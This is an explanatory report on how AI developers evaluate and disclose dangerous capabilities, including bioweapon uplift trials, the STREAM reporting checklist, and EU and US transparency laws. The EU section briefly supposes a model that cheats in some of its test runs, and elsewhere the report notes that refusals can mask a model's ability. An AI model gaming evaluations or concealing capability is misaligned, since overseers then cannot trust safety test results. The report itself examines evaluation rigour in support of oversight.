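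Anthropic has partly moved away from thresholds. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy places less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment suits mixed or incomplete evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to prove wrong than a number.

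Anthropic has since also used a better version of the argument from a stronger sibling model. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross its threshold for automating AI research because Sonnet 5 is less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning holds as long as Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold, whereas Opus 4 might not have been. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a chain of such comparisons can hide a rise in absolute ability, so the strongest model in the chain needs separate evidence that it is below the threshold.

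### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, so it directly tests whether the model helps them, which a benchmark score leaves readers to infer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main label because the name implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

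The largest randomised trial of this kind in a biology laboratory found little or no benefit from LLM assistance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and were given goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

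The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. An analysis planned after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

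Hong and colleagues took unusual care to keep their expectations from influencing the result. They registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. After the trial, they lowered the standard for successful virus production by a factor of five because of limits in the experiment, but they did so before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

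The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

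Such trials are also expensive and slow. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and by then the developers had released newer models.

### Cheaper designs

Asking people to write plans is quicker than testing them in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon ran with an outside firm on an unreleased model. In it, 527 participants with little relevant training planned attacks in fictional scenarios, 139 of them in biology.

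In each field, one group made plans using only a search engine, and another used the model. A third group first planned without the model and then revised the plan using it. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

The researchers set their criteria before collecting the data. Uplift would count as material only if some measure of plan quality rose by at least a tenth of its range and the rise was statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

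The chemistry results support the developers' best reply to Stein-Perlman. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans, yet the model did not produce material uplift. People with a search engine may have found much of the same information. An expert-level answer is therefore weak evidence of uplift, at least for planning.

The rule for material uplift was strict, so finding none in the other three fields is less conclusive than finding it in the radiological field. For instance, revising the chemical plans with the model came close to making a material difference to their operational side. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the scores are expert predictions about what would work.

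Computer-based tasks are another alternative to laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight benchmarks, but only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, which is too few to say much about novices in general.

### Measuring harmful uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a common design for these studies. They ask for three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI model alone, and people with the model. The model-only condition shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. The main measure is the uplift ratio

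U = performance with the model / performance without it

so a ratio of 1 means no change. On this measure, their review of earlier public studies found 0.94 for a RAND study of 15 teams planning biological attacks and 1.15 for an OpenAI study with 100 participants. Neither differs significantly from 1. Anthropic's trial on planning to acquire bioweapons gave 2.5 for Opus 4, which was significant. Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 2.1 in one report and 1.5 in the next. Four of the nine studies in the review did not publish the number of participants, and only one made its data public.

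The ratio is easy to understand but doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, although the second adds ten times as many successes. If people already succeed 40% of the time without AI, U can't exceed 2.5. When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, though, the absence of successes without the model could easily be chance. If none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

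Their statistical advice is based on the view that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend that a study have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as U = 5. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks. Amazon's study used one of these, the Bonferroni correction, which is another reason to be cautious about its negative results.

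A developer that wants to claim safety should use an equivalence test, which means setting a limit in advance and showing that the effect is below it, rather than reporting that it found no significant difference. By this standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than its headline result suggests. The confidence interval for its main outcome has an upper end of 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold increase for those novices, tasks and models, but not a doubling. There is no consensus on how much uplift is acceptable, so it is unclear whether this result is reassuring.

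Researchers can't ask people to make a real weapon, so they need a harmless substitute task that predicts performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing substitutes on similar tasks and accepting those that explain more than 25% of the variation in performance, which means a substitute could pass and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

Studies with people can't keep pace with new releases. The proposed remedy is to estimate uplift from benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier studies, and to run a new trial when the estimate is worrying. But models that did well on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A reliable formula would need data from many such trials, and very few exist.

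### When models saturate the tests

An easy test can rule out a danger only while models fail it. Once models score as well as experts, the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. The leading developers have largely stopped trying to rule out that their models could help someone make a known biological weapon. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make one, and OpenAI applies its High safeguards to Astra.

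The debate is now about the next higher capability level. Anthropic's version, CB-2, is the ability to stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Their scarcity also makes a human baseline hard to obtain, and no safe test comes close to the real work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers without a human baseline could ask a panel of specialists to agree on thresholds over several rounds.

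For now, the conclusion depends largely on judgement. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is based mainly on expert red-teaming, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic holds the conclusion "with some uncertainty". In June, it had described the same judgement about Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models.

Surveys fill some of the gap. OpenAI used one to help set its biological thresholds, and Anthropic has asked its staff how far its models can automate research. Developers also draw on evidence from everyday use. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 remains well below the company's human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of internal research is in line with existing trends. This evidence comes from real work, so it avoids many of the weaknesses of an artificial test. But developers can collect it only once staff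 are using the model, and there is no equivalent for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that a year without one would be weak evidence of what a model can do.

Experts can overestimate or underestimate what novices can do. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI models would complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual rate. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult for novices, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

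Developers could still structure expert judgement like a good test. In Amazon's study, the experts used a fixed scoring guide, and another expert stepped in when their scores were far apart. Before red-teaming at the highest levels, developers could similarly write down what the experts would have to see to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

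## Reporting checklists and what published reports leave out

STREAM, an August 2025 checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 details to include in reports on dangerous-capability tests. It is the most detailed of several recent formats for reporting such tests. One item is a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Published reports leave out many of the 28 details, including some that would take only a sentence.

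### How STREAM works

STREAM grew out of an earlier checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, wrote for analysing reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three lead authors each extended that checklist independently. The team then merged their drafts and revised the result using comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two published model reports, and the team clarified wording that had caused problems.

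The STREAM team wanted to avoid asking for much more work than a rigorous test already involves, and it changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. Those reviewers included AI companies, whose reports STREAM is meant to improve, so the standard is partly a compromise with them.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller version. The table gives one example from each of the six categories.

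| Category | Number of criteria | Example of the minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which ability the test measures, and which kind of attacker and misuse it concerns | Why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limitations |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Whether anyone checked an automated judge against people or another judge | How closely they agreed |
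| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, for instance in hours |
| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How much time and which resources the human participants had | How testers motivated them, and how long they spent on a typical question |
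| Results interpretation | 5 | Some indication of how long staff had to consider the results before release | A rough figure, such as a number of days |

A report earns half a point for meeting all the minimum requirements and a full point if it also gives most of the extra detail. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies, and they award half points only to recognise good-faith efforts.

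The criteria on interpretation are the most unusual. Developers should predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. If they release its weights, they should also predict this for the next one to two years. They should describe any serious disagreement among their staff. In the invented example of good practice, three of eight team members dispute the risk rating, and the report explains what each of them thought and how the company responded.

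STREAM requires all the information used to score a report to be in a single document, so a human baseline that appears only in the paper introducing a benchmark doesn't count. Withholding sensitive details doesn't lower the score if the developer shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that body's attestation, a published statement made after seeing the withheld details.

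STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly easy, but they offer only preliminary advice for uplift studies, and red-teaming would also need its own criteria. STREAM also excludes risks from a developer's own use of a model before release, for which IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a separate format. STREAM assesses only the reporting, not the tests themselves. McCaslin and colleagues planned to revise it as the science of testing matured, but no second version appears to have come out by December 2026.

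### A thin sentence rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "Model X scored 41% on a virology test, below our threshold." The same invented result, reported with the kind of detail STREAM requires, might read as follows.

> We used this test to judge whether Model X could give a novice expert-level advice on laboratory work with viruses. Two virologists wrote its 200 unpublished questions about failed experiments, and two others checked the answers. The model got credit for a question only if it picked every correct option out of five. We tested the released version with its content filters off, web access on and a limit of 100,000 tokens per question. Over five runs it averaged 41% (95% confidence interval 35% to 47%), and its best run was 45%. Without web access it averaged 33%. It refused 24 questions in every run, and we marked those as wrong. Marking them as right would raise the average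 to 53%. Twelve virologists with doctorates, recruited through a professional society, averaged 50% (43% to 57%). They had eight hours, web access and a bonus for high scores. Before testing, we told a government institute that we would treat a score below 50% as strong evidence that the model lacks this ability. Because of the refusals, we do not draw that conclusion, although two of our seven evaluators thought the score was low enough to do so. We are keeping our stricter safeguards. The team had nine days to consider the results before release. We expect our next model, due within six months, to score above 50%.

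| Addition | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The ability and the type of user | Whether the test is relevant to a realistic danger |
| The number of questions, and who wrote and checked them | How precise the score can be, and how reliable the answer key is |
| The answer format | How much guessing could help (about 3% of guesses would be right here) |
| The version tested, with filters off | Whether the result applies to the released model, and whether the filters could have lowered the score |
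| Tools, token limit and the result without web access | How hard the testers tried, and how much the set-up matters |
| The confidence interval and the best run | Whether luck could explain a score below 50% |
| The number of refusals | How much ability the refusals could hide |
| The experts' score and working conditions | Whether 50% is a fair threshold, and how uncertain it is |
| The threshold, registered in advance | Whether the developer moved it after seeing the score |
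| The disagreement, the nine days and the forecast | How contested and how rushed the decision was, and how soon it may be out of date |

The thin sentence was accurate but would have misled most readers. The score is below the threshold, but it would have reached 50% if the model had correctly answered 18 of the 24 questions it refused. Real models can refuse far more often. In one round of its human pathology and molecular biology tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions.

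The longer version takes only two paragraphs, and it still wouldn't earn full marks. It doesn't include a sample question and answer, which the developer could partly redact, and it doesn't describe the prompts or how the testers designed them.

### Three reports against the standard

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and that published enough detail to score. Some other developers had released no report for their leading model, or had written too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

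Two analysts scored most of the tests independently and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed each judgement and settled the few disagreements by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The authors sent their findings to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply when people grade the answers, and three others when a model does. Another three apply when there is a human baseline, and two when there isn't. One test therefore has to meet at most 23 criteria, or 19 if it is multiple-choice and has no human baseline.

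The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Each report left out the minimum information for at least 45% of the criteria, even on the test it documented best.

The companies often left out different things. All three used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A reader needs both to tell whether a model beat the experts. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports met the criterion partly or fully, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. Much of the missing information, such as the number of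 questions or the experts' scores, was already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

No report met the other seven criteria even partly. One of these was including a sample question, which matters most when a test is private. Anthropic described 33 private questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps towards making one, but readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear that a sample question would help attackers or leak into training data. But OpenAI had published a partly redacted one in earlier work, and a single leaked question would do little damage to a benchmark.

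All three reports also lacked full details of elicitation. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep their methods private, but an outside body could attest that the testers had followed good practice without revealing those methods. Leaving out the conditions that would refute the developer's conclusion is harder to excuse. OpenAI's own policy already provided for "indicative thresholds", so the company mostly needed to publish what it had.

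All three authors who assigned these scores had also helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. The single-document rule also counts against a developer that puts details elsewhere, even if a determined reader could find them. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison can't show whether the standard has changed how developers report. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but testing that would require scoring the 2026 reports in the same way.

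### What other formats add

STREAM includes little about the testers, apart from those who write or grade a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that also covers who carried out an evaluation, how the developer chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed their work. These details help readers decide how much weight to give a result. For example, a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence if the testers had only two days and no access to the model without its safeguards.

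They scored 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Feature | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the evaluators carried it out | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
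| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, including selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about integrity, and those three mostly described arrangements for the people who provided human baselines rather than for the evaluators. None specified when its results would no longer apply, for example after substantial further training. The three-point scale is crude, but it still shows that reports describe the test far better than the relationship between tester and developer. Reporting also varied within companies; for example, the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents across all the features ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

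*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire, developed at Meta, for documenting a test independently of any model. Its 27 questions fall into five groups: who made the test and why, what it measures, where its data came from, how scoring works, and how reliable and valid it is. The designer can fill it in once for everyone who uses the test. The question about purpose is useful because a quick diagnostic test for engineers may be a poor basis for a release decision. Official guidance, such as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also tells evaluators to state which uses an evaluation is meant to inform.

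A factsheet saves repetition, but a developer that only links to one will not satisfy STREAM, which requires the information in the model report itself. A short summary in the report with a link to the full factsheet would serve readers best. The developer would still have to describe any changes it made to the test, since the test's designer could not have known about them.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) review 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports, then design a short table to summarize a model's results. The table lists each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method, as well as the languages tested and any risk assessments by outsiders. They also want developers to publish a procedure for disputing claims, with a named team and response deadlines. The other formats focus much more on what a report should contain than on how to handle mistakes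 that readers find.

They tried to fill in the table for three models and often could not.

- For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric or the prompting method behind any of the 13 benchmark scores they collected. Google mentioned a safety review but published no findings from it.
- For Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the release post said that training had covered 119 languages, but not clearly which of them had been part of the tests. They found no safety evaluations.
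- For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish far more than most, safety results from six datasets appeared as a single average. Readers could not tell whether the model did badly on, say, toxic language.

None of the three had a clear procedure for disputing the results. These are smaller or older models than those that raise the most serious safety concerns, and three cases can't represent the industry. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their format helps readers.

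### Missing details on a larger scale

All these formats rely on somebody to fill in a form. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that developers have historically been slow to adopt such forms, and they built software that instead collects existing results and shows what is missing. By June 2026 the software covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. This project is separate from EvalCards, despite the similar name.

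The software replaces a benchmark's name with a more exact description. For example, it shows that GPT-5's score of 99.4% on MATH comes from a version called MATH-500, as run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The software also checks whether each result includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For AI agents, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each attempt.

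At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For agents, no result included the evaluation plan or the limits on an attempt. These omissions are serious because the limits can determine whether an agent succeeds.

For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may arise because the software imports results directly from common testing tools, which can record settings automatically and which outsiders may use more often.

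The project's figure for documentation needs even more caution. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the information that Ghosh and colleagues look for, equivalent to three of 28 fields. But the software found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so most had little chance of scoring well. Two of the fields, including a link to an advance registration of the test, were empty for every benchmark. The low figure shows how little a reader can find in one place, but it probably understates how much benchmark designers have documented overall.

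For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only the developer or only outsiders had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% tolerance in 94 of 181 cases. The tolerance ignores sample size, so chance may explain some of these differences. Even so, a reader who finds a single published score has good reason to expect that another tester might get a noticeably different one.

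Scores from the same developer may not be comparable either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that readers should generally not compare its results with those in earlier system cards, because the company's graders, datasets and policies change. OpenAI reran some older models to provide a fair comparison. A checklist that covers one report at a time can't solve this problem unless developers also state what has changed since the previous report.

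### Scorecards for companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that scores whole companies on 100 indicators of openness. The indicators cover more than testing, and the new ones include some on how companies acquire their data. According to Stanford University (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

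That fall does not show that companies became 18 points less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators for the first time since 2023, making several of them stricter so that companies would earn points only for useful information. It also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. A fair comparison would score the same companies on the same indicators in both years. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

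A company's total score is of limited use for assessing a safety claim, because a developer could gain points by describing its data and still say little about how it tested for biological risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is more helpful for this purpose. It sets out eight companies' tests side by side, so readers can see what a company left out. It reports, for instance, that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version and did not test the model for chemical risks.

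The index is better evidence about incentives. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, with little sign of industry-wide pressure. If that is right, a voluntary checklist will mostly improve the reports of companies that already want to write good ones.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

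McCaslin and colleagues cite a precedent in medicine, where many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials that dates from 1996. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined 50 studies of its effects, covering more than 16,000 trials. Trials in endorsing journals had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which means preventing the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Authors described it adequately in 45% of trials in endorsing journals and 22% elsewhere.

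This suggests that checklists help, but more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still lacked an important detail. The journals that endorse CONSORT may also be better run in other ways, so the checklist may not explain all of the difference.

Checklists probably have a weaker effect on model reports. A medical journal can refuse to publish a trial report until it includes the missing information, and machine learning conferences can do the same with their own reproducibility checklist. Developers publish their model reports themselves, often on a tight commercial schedule, and no outside editor or reviewer can require them to add what is missing first.

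Checklists also encourage box-ticking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions. For example, they would ask whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. This makes vague answers harder to give, but a specific answer can still describe poor practice. A developer that never checked its automated judge against human judgments can get full credit by admitting this and briefly explaining why. This is deliberate, because the admission is useful to readers. But someone who looks only at the total score might conclude that a weak, candidly reported test was strong.

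Totals also give every criterion the same weight, so stating the number of questions counts as much as explaining what would have refuted the conclusion. If companies start to compete on their totals, they can improve most easily by adding the simplest details first. The criteria a report fails are therefore more informative than its total, and the most useful ones to check first are elicitation, uncertainty and the link between the model's score and the conclusion.

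A checklist cannot detect a false answer. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, a case McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning, and a more detailed form would not have stopped it. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own format, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action. Detailed answers still make a false claim easier to check and harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

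A more practical objection, raised by Staufer and colleagues, is that writing thorough reports could take effort away from testing, especially for small organisations. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria need only a few sentences and that their three-page template may even save time. They are probably right about facts the testers already know, such as the number of runs. But a human baseline or a comparison of several set-ups is extra work if the developer has not already done it, although STREAM lets developers explain why they did not.

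Demands for fuller reporting can also make documents longer without making them better. OLMo 2's developers were unusually open, but Dhar and colleagues found that the results were spread over so many tables in the paper and its appendix that it was hard to get an overview.

Long reports are also hard to use for people who have to act on them. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers, who are short of time and often lack technical training, tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. Ghosh and colleagues therefore offer two views of the same record. Researchers see a list of missing settings, while other readers see a plain statement such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

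## What the law requires to be published and what may be withheld

A regulator, unlike an outside reviewer, can make a developer supply missing details. Two laws on frontier models apply in December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. A third, New York's RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the EU rules require much detail about how a developer ran its tests, and most of it goes to the regulator, not the public.

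### The European Union

*Article 55* of the AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. According to *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act, evaluation is particularly important before a model's first release, and testers can be in-house or independent.

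Annex XI of the Act lists what the developer must document, including its evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and how it looked for the model's limitations. The developer must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but does not have to publish it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detailed rules. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each developer to have a framework that describes and justifies its risk thresholds. The developer must settle the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and record any later changes and the reasons for them. This makes it harder to change a threshold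 unnoticed after a bad result.

The developer must also send the AI Office a model report on each model, normally by the time of release. The report has to include:

- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold
- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
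- any available reports from independent outside evaluators

The AI Office should therefore receive examples from the tests and a statement of what would undermine the conclusion, neither of which Reed and colleagues could find in the 2025 reports they scored. Five examples are few, though the AI Office can ask for more. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five random runs contained no cheating.

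The public gets much less. Developers that follow the Code publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summaries need only describe the results at a high level, and the Code does not require them to include sample sizes or confidence intervals.

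Since the regulator sees far more than anyone else, it needs the staff to read the reports critically. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled.

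### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more extensive duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

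The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. A developer could probably meet the duty to summarise its results with a few sentences no more detailed than "Model X scored 41% on a virology test, below our threshold."

SB 53 sets stricter rules for redactions. Developers can redact published documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

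A developer can prepare for the Californian and EU rules together. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53.

A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The governor and legislators then agreed to rewrite it largely along the lines of SB 53, which has no such requirement.

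| Law | Position in December 2026 | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers following the Code | In force, and enforceable since August | Full framework and model report, with sample outputs | Summaries, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments for the developer's internal use of its models | The framework, and a summary of assessments and results for each new model |
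| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet applicable | Not yet applicable |

### Official guidance

Voluntary government guidance recommends reporting more methodological detail than these laws make public. NIST's AI 800-2, first issued as a draft in January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing the objective to reporting the results. It includes uncertainty analysis as part of the evaluation and advises evaluators to qualify their claims.

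Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published broader advice as part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes. Under this advice, evaluators should report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. They should also explain why they chose their measures and how far people checked any automated scoring.

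The amount of detail published should depend on the risk the system poses, but the default is as much openness as possible. The EU Code has the opposite default, under which the developer publishes only what is necessary. The statistical advice, to compare two models by whether their confidence intervals overlap, is less careful because this check can miss real differences.

The Canadian post also refers evaluators to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the post, such templates will probably become more common, but rigid ones could encourage gaming.

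### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. It opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Early news coverage did not identify any specific conduct under investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC also planned to ask METR for information, so the inquiry could extend to evidence held by outside evaluators.

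On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

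The law on deception could plausibly apply to unsupported safety claims. Under the FTC's long-standing policies, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and if it says that tests prove the claim, it must have tests that prove it.

The FTC has already applied this to AI products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text.

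A claim on a sales page that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests would be a fairly similar case. A system card that places a model below the company's own Critical threshold would be harder to challenge, because that conclusion is partly a judgement and comes with caveats. The company could also argue that customers don't choose a product on that basis. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the subpoenas, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Their case concerns everyday safety more than catastrophic risk.

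SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely drew too strong a conclusion from a weak test might therefore escape liability.

### The unpublished US testing framework

The US government reviews some models before release under a voluntary framework that it has not published. The White House said it had finalised the framework by 1 August 2026. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested a copy in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's case that the public needs to know how the government decides which models are approved. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for the framework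 to be published, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

The first response was 132 pages of records, nearly all of them redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

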